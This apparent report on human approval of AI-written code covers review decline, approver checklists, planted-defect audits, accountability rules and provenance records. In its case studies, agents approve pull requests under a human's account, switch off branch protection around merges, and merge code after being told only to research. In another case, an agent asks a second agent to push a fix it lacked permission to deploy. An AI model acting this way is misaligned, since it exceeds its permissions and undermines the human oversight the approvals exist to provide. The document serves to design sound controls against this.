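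*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports a decline in human review, across 224 organizations with AI projects. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for code not identified as AI-written dropped to the rate for AI-written code. The study could detect only AI use that left a trace, so some of the code not identified as AI-written probably was.

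Figures from Trellis (2026) show why a company should count unreviewed changes separately. Comments per pull request fell from 0.67 to 0.51, but comments per reviewed pull request fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. If all comments came from reviews, the share of pull requests reviewed fell from about 75% to 61%, and most of the decline in comments came from people skipping reviews rather than commenting less in each one.

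#### Accounts from inside the teams

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The company averaged 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Because it was making about 2.5 times as many changes, incidents per change were about a third lower than in 2024 in the first quarter and about a sixth higher in the second. Honeycomb concludes that incidents roughly follow the volume of changes. None of them was catastrophic, but in the second quarter the engineers who respond to incidents had nearly three times as many to handle as in 2024.

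Review can fail as easily when one pull request is too large as when there are too many. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a pull request at Google's Office of the CTO that no single reviewer could grasp. The team split it into a chain of pull requests that depended on one another. Reviewers approved some while related ones waited, and by the end of the week the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. It would be better to split the work in the specification, before the agent writes any code.

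Long queues also put pressure on approvers. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that the median wait for a first review at Assembled, which Wang co-founded, rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted agents. The engineers wrote much more code but merged only slightly more. In response, Assembled built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes.

### What the approver should receive

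An approver who gets only a diff has to work out what the change is for. The pipeline can collect the other information the approver needs and request approval only when that information is complete.

| Item | For the upload endpoint | What the approver does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request and the specification | Only the ticket's owner may add a file | Reads them first and notes what could go wrong |
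| The scope of the change | Changed files beside the permitted ones, and one new package | Sends the change back if any file is unexplained |
| Scan and test results | All pass, with one exception for the PDF package | Checks that they apply to the final version and that the exception makes sense |
| The AI reviewers' findings | Two fixed, one closed as a false alarm | Checks the reason for closing the third |
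| What the agent did not test | It never logged in as a second customer | Tests it, or sends the change back |
| The plan for undoing the release | A switch that turns uploads off | Considers what harm the switch can't undo |

Teams often leave out the list of what was not tested. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation requires AI tools that look for bugs to state when they could not build or test a fix, because maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes.

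Boonstra's team also attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, covering what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. The guide can save a reviewer a lot of searching, but a separate reviewing model should write it, because the agent that wrote the code would probably omit whatever it had overlooked.

Approvers also need to know the code well enough to overrule an AI reviewer. At Honeycomb, an AI reviewer reported a serious race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) in a cache. Ian Wilkes, a senior engineer, replied that the cache only stored directory names and that the finding was false. Someone who knew the code less well might have asked for unnecessary defenses.

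### What to test outside the diff

A diff shows the lines that changed, but the worst problem may be in a file that the agent should have changed and didn't. For the upload endpoint, the approver could work through these steps:

1. Write one sentence, without copying the agent's description, on what the change does and who could be harmed if it is wrong. An approver who can't do this isn't ready to approve.
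2. Judge the structure before the details. Wilkes wouldn't comment on individual lines of one AI-written change until its author had reworked the structure, and then left 12 comments.
3. Read closely the code that decides who can open, replace or delete a file. It deserves more time than the code that formats error messages.
4. Run the endpoint in a test environment. Upload a file as one customer and try to open its link as another. Then move the ticket to a different customer and see whether the old owner's link still works.
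5. Look for related code that didn't change. The company may have a job that erases a customer's data on request, written when tickets contained only text. If the agent never touched it, it won't delete attachments.
6. Ask about facts that aren't in the repository. The sales team may have promised a customer that its files would stay in one country.

When people are busy, they are most likely to skip steps 4 and 5, because nothing in the diff reminds them. A team can write these steps into the specification as acceptance tests. The agent can then automate most of the tests, and the approver can spend the time checking what the specification missed.

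### The two sign-off points

The two human approvers in AWS's framework, after the security scans and before deployment, should answer different questions. Otherwise, the second will repeat the first one's decision.

At the first approval, before the merge, the approver decides whether this is the change the company wants and whether it works. At the second, after the integration tests, someone decides whether to release it now. That person checks that any exceptions are still valid, that the team has tested the rollback plan, and that somebody will be watching when customers start to use the feature. The sign-off should name the exact build and expire if anyone rebuilds it.

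The second sign-off is hard to keep up at a company that deploys often. Honeycomb deploys 12 to 14 times on a typical workday, with about 70 pull requests in total. Anyone who had to approve every deployment would soon do it by reflex. Such a company can deploy risky features switched off and require a person's approval to turn them on. The upload endpoint could then reach production with uploads off, and the second approver would make one decision, whether to turn them on.

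### Conditions that actually block the merge

Boonstra's team works across time zones, and waiting for a colleague to wake up could take 12 hours, so reviewers approve some changes on the condition that the tests pass. This is safe if the repository enforces the condition. Otherwise, the approval counts immediately, and nothing in the repository stops the change from being merged before the tests pass.

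| What the approver writes | What can happen | A version that blocks |
|---|---|---|
| "Approved once the tests pass" | Someone merges without the tests, unless they are a required check | The same words, with those tests as a required check |
| "Approved, but please fix who can open the links" | Someone merges the change before fixing it | A request for changes: "A customer who doesn't own the ticket must get a 403 or 404. Add a test that fails without the ownership check." |
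| "Don't launch without a virus scanner" | Nobody rereads the comment after the merge | "The upload switch stays off until the scanner rejects our test file," with a pipeline check that enforces it |

On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. In a repository that requires reviews, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the merge until that person approves or somebody with permission dismisses the request. A company should give that permission to only a few people and to no agents.

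The condition should describe a result that someone can observe. An agent can respond to "make access more secure" with almost any edit and report that it has finished. This is harder when the condition is a specific error code for a specific customer.

### When to bring in a second approver

Half of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed require an additional human review for high-risk changes. A change's risk tier should already determine the minimum number of approvers, but the first approver should also ask for another in three situations:

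- The first approver wrote the prompt or told the agent how to fix a problem, and would now be judging their own idea.
- Part of the change is still unclear to the first approver after a reasonable effort.
- The decision needs two kinds of expertise.

The upload endpoint needs two kinds of approver. A security engineer can judge who is able to open a file, and the support product's manager can decide how long to keep attachments. If both approve the change as a whole, each may assume the other checked the permissions.

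A second approver is useful only if that person feels able to refuse. At Honeycomb, Wilkes pushed back through three rounds on an AI-written optimization by another senior engineer, who eventually closed it and shipped a simpler version with roughly 80% of the benefit and 10% of the complexity. That engineer regards this as the easy case. It is harder for a junior engineer to block a senior colleague's change, and a company should find out whether that ever happens.

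### How to tell that approvals are empty

The repository records the same approval whether the reviewer read the change carefully or just clicked a button. The company has to infer which happened from patterns, and each pattern can have an innocent explanation.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | People approve large changes within minutes | They had read an earlier version |
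| Rate of requested changes | Close to zero for months | Tests and AI review had already caught the problems |
| Share of approvals with a written comment | It falls as the number of changes rises | The changes have become simpler |
| Planted defects caught | Approvers miss most of them | The defects were unrealistic or too obscure |

Review time is the easiest part of an approval to measure. Someone who approves a 600-line change after two minutes would have had to read five lines a second. Repositories usually record when a person approved a change but not when they opened it, so the gaps between approvals give a rough upper limit on review time. If somebody approves five changes within four minutes, the last four probably got about a minute each on average, unless the approver had read them beforehand.

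*Comprehension Audits* gives usable definitions of two further measures. The review rate is the share of pull requests with at least one formal review by a person other than the author. The comment rate is the number of human comments per thousand changed lines in reviewed pull requests. It counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so that one long argument doesn't distort the result.

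He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They warn that a measure becomes less reliable once people have to hit it. For example, if a company rewards reviewers for commenting, they can write "nice work" on every change. These figures are better for spotting problems than for grading people.

#### Planting defects

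A company can test its approvers directly by planting a defect, because it knows they should reject it. Anthropic tested permission prompts this way, and its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. For code, a team could send its approvers the same kind of planted bugs that it uses to test an AI reviewer.

Measuring a catch rate takes many such tests. If approvers catch five of ten planted defects in a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 19% to 81%. After a year, with 20 of 40 caught, the interval would still be 34% to 66%. That is precise enough to judge a whole team but not to compare individual approvers.

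Approvers should know that the company plants defects, but not when, because secret tests could make them suspicious of their colleagues. However, approvers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. The measured detection rate is therefore probably a little higher than the usual rate, which makes a poor result more worrying.

If approvals turn out to be empty, telling people to concentrate won't achieve much. The company can limit how many changes each person approves in a day, make changes smaller or move more of the safest ones to automated approval. Boonstra's team set quiet hours so that approval requests don't arrive in the evening or at weekends. Another account from Honeycomb describes some people getting stuck as reviewers. While they reviewed, they produced nothing for others to review, and the colleagues waiting for them started more work. Rotating the reviewer role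 would spread the work.

### What a sign-off asserts

An approval records that an authorized person gave it but, as Farrag and Saber point out, not what that person understood. They cite other researchers who call approving without understanding "ritual review."

AI vendors' terms make the customer responsible for the code. Cursor's terms leave the user to evaluate any suggestion, although its documentation describes a product that can evaluate code and record an approval itself. A company that turns on such a feature is still responsible for the result. The terms divide responsibility only between the vendor and the company, so they don't determine what the company owes one of its own customers whose passport photograph leaks, or which employee is at fault.

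The Linux kernel has the clearest public rule on who may sign. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name, which certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short legal statement. The kernel's documentation forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, make sure it complies with the license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

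The rule combines a legal claim with a moral one. As Halfbuilt explains, the certificate covers the right to submit the code and does not promise that the code works. The duty to review the code and answer for it comes from the project's own rules. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the maintainers who discussed the policy in 2025 insisted on human accountability. According to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026), the signer is responsible for the code's quality and for any problems it causes, including legal ones.

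The kernel project has since dropped a different rule, which asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that the maintainers agreed to abandon the tag in October 2026. Only about 10% of the changes for version 7.3 carried it, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule can make a project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

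A signature doesn't guarantee that understanding. In 2025, a maintainer submitted a change without disclosing that a language model had written all of it. Other people reviewed and tested it, but it still made part of the kernel slower. According to a report reposted by SoylentNews, Torvalds admitted that nobody had reviewed it properly, partly because it had no AI label. This supports Pinchart's view that disclosure helps reviewers, although labels don't help much if most people omit them. A company can require disclosure more easily than an open-source project because it controls its developers' tools.

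It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they couldn't really make. Farrag and Saber borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An approver with 40 changes to clear in a morning is in that position. Anyone who approves a change needs the time to examine it and the authority to refuse it.

A company can make its sign-offs more informative by having approvers of high-risk changes write down what they are accepting. For the upload endpoint, the security engineer could write:

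> I approve this version. I read the code that decides who can open a file, and I tested it as two customers. I did not examine the PDF package, whose known vulnerability we have accepted for 30 days. Uploads must stay off until the virus scanner works.

The statement takes a minute to write and shows the second approver what still needs checking. If it turns out to be false, the company can tell whether the approver was careless or made an honest mistake, which it couldn't do from a green tick alone.

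## Separating agents' accounts from people's and proving who approved

Even a careful sign-off proves little if an agent could have posted it from the engineer's account. On GitHub, an approval records an account, a revision, a verdict and a time. Companies treat it as evidence that a second person examined the change, which assumes that only one person uses each account. When agents work under a developer's login, one agent can write a change and another can review and approve it, and the repository will show an ordinary approval from that developer.

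### 71 approvals at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This*, Manji (2026) measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for lenders. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to show, as evidence of change control, that someone other than the author had approved every change to the main branch.

Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and two engineers also used agents. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which could open pull requests, approve them, merge them and change branch protection.

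The company merged 786 pull requests between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and agents had a part in about 84% of them. Manji compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. From October 3, when the approval rule was fully in force, the team merged 263 changes into the main branch, not counting a bot's dependency updates. Every one had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker of an agent's work.

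For those 71 changes, a session typically reviewed an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest version and then approved it. Manji had made some of the approval decisions and left others to the session, but nobody recorded which, so it is now impossible to find out. By mid-October, 43 of the changes had reached production, and Manji expects an auditor to read their approvals as the technical lead's own. Bashi plans to disclose the practice.

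The other 192 changes had approvals from the engineers' accounts, but agents contributed to some of those approvals. One engineer described using review agents that read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer said they then check the findings and decide whether to post. This engineer also approved two changes "with one precondition." GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both changes with the precondition unmet.

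Counts of who merges code can miss this kind of delegation. *Collaborator or Assistant* (Chung, 2026) classified 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools and found that people almost always made the final merge decision, even with tools whose agents started at least 96% of the work. Agents are often easier to identify in the public projects that such studies use, but a count based on accounts still can't detect an agent that uses a person's login.

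### The gate test

GitHub was supposed to enforce Bashi's rule, but Manji also wrote a test that works out from the records whether each merge complied. For one merged pull request, it goes as follows:

1. Note the author, the time of the merge and the pull request's final commit, which is the exact revision merged.
2. Look for an approval of that commit, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. Ignore approvals that GitHub or a person has dismissed, or that the same reviewer later replaced with a different verdict.
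3. Find all runs of the required check on that commit that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails the test.
4. Take the run that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.

A merge passes only if it has both a valid approval and a valid check. Two merges from October 14 show the difference. Agents had built a user interface redesign as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the branch of the one below. Only the lowest, #1337, targeted the main branch.

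| | #1337, into the main branch | #1344, into a working branch |
|---|---|---|
| Time of merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Approval from another account | At 17:51:59, for the revision merged | Between 17:05 and 17:15, for an earlier revision |
| Required check on the revision merged | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 and passed | Started at 17:27:29, after the merge |
| Result | Pass | Fail, on both conditions |

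An engineer had approved all eight pull requests. The agent coordinating the work then merged the upper seven from the top down, with a single command, in 58 seconds. Merging #1345 gave #1344 a new final commit, which nobody had approved and no check had tested. The command merged #1344 nine seconds later. Six of the seven merges failed the test for this reason.

GitHub allowed all seven because Bashi protected only its main and production branches. The protection worked when the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the main branch. GitHub dismissed the old approval of #1337, the engineer approved the new version, and the check passed before the merge.

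Bashi had deliberately left merges between working branches unrestricted, so the agent broke no rule. But the history records seven merges as Manji's, though an agent planned and carried them out. The engineer's last approval also covered the whole change at once, and the record doesn't show whether the engineer read it as closely as the separate parts.

#### Where merges escaped the gate

GitHub enforces the same two conditions on protected branches, so every merge there should pass the test. The test is useful for finding merges that bypassed enforcement. The table leaves out the dependency bot.

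| Period and destination | Merges | Passed the test | Main reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 to September 27, all branches | 391 | 103 | Administrators could merge without approval |
| September 28 to October 2, all branches | 59 | 41 | Agents switched enforcement off around merges |
| October 3 to 16, main branch | 263 | 263 | None failed |
| October 3 to 16, other branches | 10 | 4 | The stack was outside the protection |

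On September 25, an agent session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session undid that change. That session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From September 30, scripts repeatedly switched off enforcement for administrators just before a merge and switched it back on just after.

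The team had recorded an emergency change for urgent security work that covered all but one of the merges from September 29 on, so the agents were not escaping human control. Of the 17 merges that broke the rule between September 28 and October 2, 13 got an approval afterward and four never did. But agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts, and they could suspend the approval rule with the same account that let them approve code.

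While enforcement was off on October 1, the team's merge script was the only remaining safeguard, and it had a bug. After somebody re-ran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check. It merged four pull requests and logged them as passing. Three had failed the check, and the check had not run on the fourth before the merge. The script now reads the result of the required check on the exact commit.

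Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji responded to problems like this by writing corrections into files that later sessions read. Of 45 corrections, three were backed by a technical mechanism, seven were partly backed by one, and 35 were only instructions. An AI model helped classify them, and nobody independently repeated the classification.

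The study covers one startup with three developers, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights and managed the two engineers who described their reviewing. The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so they can't show whether agents also submitted the engineers' approvals. However, the main counts come from GitHub's records, and they reflect badly on a control that Manji wanted to show an auditor. The study is good evidence that agents can submit a person's approvals under a rule that seems to work, but it can't show how common this is.

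The gate test has the same weakness as the rule. It compares accounts, so it passed all 71 changes. A company could also require approval to come from an account no agent can use, but it would first need such accounts.

### What contracts require and what platforms record

Farrag and Saber found a similar gap in vendors' documents. They compared the documentation of four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) with 18 contracts and policies from seven vendors. They followed a change through nine events, from assigning the task to deployment. At each event, they looked for who may act, who acted, who has to check, who is responsible and what record remains.

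Like Cursor's terms, most of the contracts leave the user to check the output. GitHub's terms for individual users, for example, include a duty to review, test and validate it, although the three documents for volume-license customers that Farrag and Saber searched state no such duty. The platforms record that somebody approved a change, but Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record that the required check took place. The contracts refer to output in general, and none mentions pull requests, code review or merging, so they don't tie the duty to any event that a repository records.

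Farrag and Saber sorted the controls by whether the product will not continue until the check has happened, and whether a person does the checking.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| The control compels the check | Required approvals; a click to let the pipeline run on Copilot's changes | Required tests; Cursor's approval of low-risk pull requests |
| The control doesn't compel the check | Advice to review the code before merging | AI reviewers that only comment |

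The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these questions because it can describe either required approvals or advice. A team can use the grid to see which of its controls would stop a merge if nobody had time to look. Bashi's approval rule was meant to require a check by a person, but for 71 merges nobody can say which column the rule belongs in.

Requiring a person to act doesn't ensure that they think about what they are approving. By default, GitHub waits for someone to click a button before it runs the pipeline on Copilot's changes, but that person can click without reading the changes. Customers can also turn off, or may be able to bypass, 13 of the 15 controls that compel a check. Vendors state the default setting for only six of the 15, so a company has to look at its own configuration.

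GitHub's audit log, which records events across an organization, goes back only 180 days and has no field showing whether a submitted review approved the change or only commented on it. But Manji's test read each review's verdict, account and revision from the pull requests themselves, so Farrag and Saber seem to go too far in concluding that, seven months after a merge, the published record can't show who endorsed the change. Neither the audit log nor the pull request shows what the approver examined.

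Claims that something is missing from a set of documents are easy to get wrong. Other readers refuted five of Farrag and Saber's eight specific claims of this kind. Two people read the pages in full to reach the broader finding about missing records, but that finding covers documentation from August 2026, not what companies do. A company can keep its own record of checks, and few vendors' settings would prevent that.

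They also cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who manually inspected 717 reviewed pull requests from agents. Only 15.4% of the merged ones showed explicit involvement by a reviewer, and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. A person can read a change without leaving a trace, so these percentages don't measure how many changes people read.

### Accounts and rules that keep agents out of approvals

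GitHub has settings that would have prevented much of what happened at Bashi. Each leaves a gap that another has to cover. Bashi had tried almost none of them when Manji wrote, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work together.

#### Separate identities for agents

Each agent, or each agent role, should have its own account with only the permissions its job needs. The history then shows which actions came from agents. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields, available to companies with an enterprise account, that mark an agent's action, identify its session and show who initiated it.

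Giving an agent its own account doesn't stop it from approving changes. On GitHub, according to Manji, the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. The agent can also still use a person's account if it can reach the login, as it can when a developer is signed in to GitHub on the laptop where the agent runs and no sandbox blocks its access.

Farrag and Saber report that Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent from approving its own pull request, or from merging one that no human has approved, unless a person overrides the block. But if another session has submitted an approval through a person's account, the mode's classifier may well treat that approval as a human's.

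#### Code owners who are all people

The rule that counts approvals has to exclude those from agents, especially now that GitHub lets companies count Copilot's. Requiring a code owner's approval does this if all the owners are people, as in the support-ticket project's CODEOWNERS file. GitHub reads that file from the branch the change will merge into, so an agent can't exempt a change by editing the file in the same pull request.

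Mistakes in the list of code owners can leave files without an owner. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that anyone with write access can approve changes to such files, so an agent whose own account has write access can approve them too. If the line for the upload folder names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write access, GitHub doesn't assign that team as an owner. It also skips any line with invalid syntax. GitHub lists these errors for each repository, and the pipeline can read the error list and fail if it isn't empty.

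This rule depends on agents and people having separate identities. Bashi would surely have listed its technical lead as a code owner, and the rule would then have accepted all 71 approvals.

#### Approval of the latest push by someone else

GitHub can require someone other than the author to approve the latest push, so the author can't add code after a colleague's approval and merge it unapproved. It can also dismiss existing approvals whenever the diff changes, which GitHub calls safer for companies worried about unapproved code in approved pull requests.

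Dismissing approvals creates extra work. After September 28, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at Bashi, affecting a quarter of pull requests. Only 26 followed new commits on top of the approved ones, while 29 happened because someone had merged the latest main code into the branch and 51 because someone had rewritten its history. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort." A merge queue avoids some of these repeat approvals, because authors no longer have to update their branches by hand.

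Both settings compare accounts rather than people, so if an agent pushes code from its own account, the developer who told it what to write counts as someone else and can approve the code.

#### Not counting the requester's approval

GitHub closes this gap for its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot for a change can approve it, but that approval doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. GitHub also bars people who create automations from approving the pull requests those automations produce.

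With other vendors' agents, a company may have to enforce this itself. Its pipeline can reject a change if the only approval came from the person who started the agent's session. This check requires a reliable record of who started each session.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) derives the same rule from NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires verification by someone other than the originator. The paper treats the person directing the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote. A company could use this definition to decide who counts as the author, which PCI DSS leaves open, but the definition can't stop two developers from approving each other's agents' work without reviewing it carefully.

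#### Protection settings that only people can change

GitHub's branch protection doesn't apply to administrators unless the company extends it to them. Bashi did so, but its agents used an administrator's account and could reverse the setting. It is therefore not enough to deny administrator rights to agents' own accounts. The accounts that hold those rights must also be out of agents' reach. The company should also close some less obvious ways around the rules:

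- By default, anyone with write access can report a result for a required check, so an agent could report its own success. The company can specify which app the result must come from.
- GitHub accepts a "skipped" or "neutral" result as a pass. The checks should report a failure if they did not run properly.
- Protection covers only branches whose names match a rule. A company that wants evidence for every merge has to include working branches.
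- Someone may have given an agent permission to bypass the rules. GitHub's own documentation suggests this when a rule about who may author commits blocks Copilot.

People can still switch the protection off, and may have good reason to in an emergency. Each change to the settings should produce a log entry with the time, the reason and the name of whoever decided on it. GitHub's settings page shows only the current state, and Bashi's GitHub plan did not include API access to the audit log, so Bashi had to reconstruct earlier settings from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

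Running the gate test on a schedule would show whether anybody merged without approval while the protection was off. Testing Bashi's 786 pull requests took only about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a daily run would use very few resources.

### Access through other agents

An agent with few permissions can sometimes get another agent to act for it. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates production problems. It looks for the cause in the logs, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. It has permission only to create documents, post in company chat channels and read production logs, so it can't deploy anything.

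After Anthropic upgraded the model, the incident-response agent, without being told to, contacted another Claude instance over Slack that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can access and do, and not rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. Those limits must account for the other agents it can reach.

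The incident-response agent's permission to post in chat, combined with the other agent's permissions, gave it a possible route to production, even though the chat permission looks harmless when listed alone. A company can find such routes by listing which agents each agent can contact and what those agents may do, then repeating the step for the agents that they can contact.

Suppose the company with the upload endpoint has a support agent that reads customers' tickets and can message the coding agent. Hostile text in a ticket could then reach an agent that edits the code, even though the support agent has no access to the repository. Similarly, barring a session from approving changes achieves little if it can ask another session that is allowed to approve them. At Bashi, sessions exchanged messages, and one of them approved pull requests through the lead's account.

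Anthropic has not banned such messages, and agents there now routinely talk to one another on Slack. It gives each agent an identity for a single purpose and sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to its security monitoring system. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what happened, but in this case the human gate stopped the fix, and it would have done so whichever agent had asked for the change.

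### Provenance records

Separate accounts show which agent or person acted, but an investigator may also need to know which session produced the code, what it read and who started it. The simplest provenance record is a line in the commit message naming the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this line can become detached from its code when a developer copies a commit or squashes several into one. Agents may also leave the line out. At Bashi, only 229 of the 657 pull requests that Manji linked to agents carried an explicit marker.

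Kainan and Hershman propose a more robust record, which they call agentic process evidence. It works in three steps:

1. A collector connected to the harness logs each session, including the prompts, the tools the agent used and the results.
2. When the commit exists on the main branch, the collector creates a statement that names the commit, the sessions that affected it, an owner and any reviewers. For each log, it includes a digest, a short code calculated from the log's contents that changes if anyone edits them. The collector then signs the statement.
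3. Before deployment, a gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement belongs to this commit and recalculates the digests. If the statement is missing or anything doesn't match, the gate blocks the deployment.

The signature proves that nobody has altered the statement since the collector signed it, but not that the statement is true or complete. An agent that can edit the logs or use the signing key can produce a false record with a valid signature, so Kainan and Hershman keep both out of its reach. A session that never passed through the collector leaves no log.

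The format also doesn't require an independent reviewer. The reviewer field is optional, and in one of Kainan and Hershman's examples the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A company would have to add a rule that compares the owner with the reviewer. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and report no results from using it.

Companies should keep the original logs as well as any summaries. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* describes a project in which AI-written summaries of session logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. How long the logs are kept also matters. Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days, so Bashi had none from the first eight weeks of its own study period.

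*AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can prove where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acted as it did. For an approval, a company can prove at most that the decision came from a person. Manji argues that a decision record counts as independent evidence only if it arrives through a channel the agent can't use. For example, an engineer could approve high-risk changes only from a device that runs no agents.

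For the upload endpoint, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry | Where it should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The final commit and the branch it entered | The repository |
| Sessions | The model, the harness and the log of each session | A collector outside the agent's reach |
| Requester | The developer who started the work | The company's login system |
| Required checks | The exact runs, with their times and results | The pipeline |
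| Approvals | The security engineer and the product manager, with the revision each approved | Each person's own account |
| What the approvers examined | Their written statements | The approvers themselves |
| Exceptions | The known vulnerability in the PDF package, accepted for 30 days | The person who accepted it |

A company can test these records before an auditor does by picking ten merged changes at random and giving them to someone who didn't work on them. Using only the records, that person should be able to tell who decided to accept each change, whether the approver saw the exact version merged, whether the tests passed first, and whether any control was switched off at the time. If the person checking has to ask a colleague, the records are incomplete.
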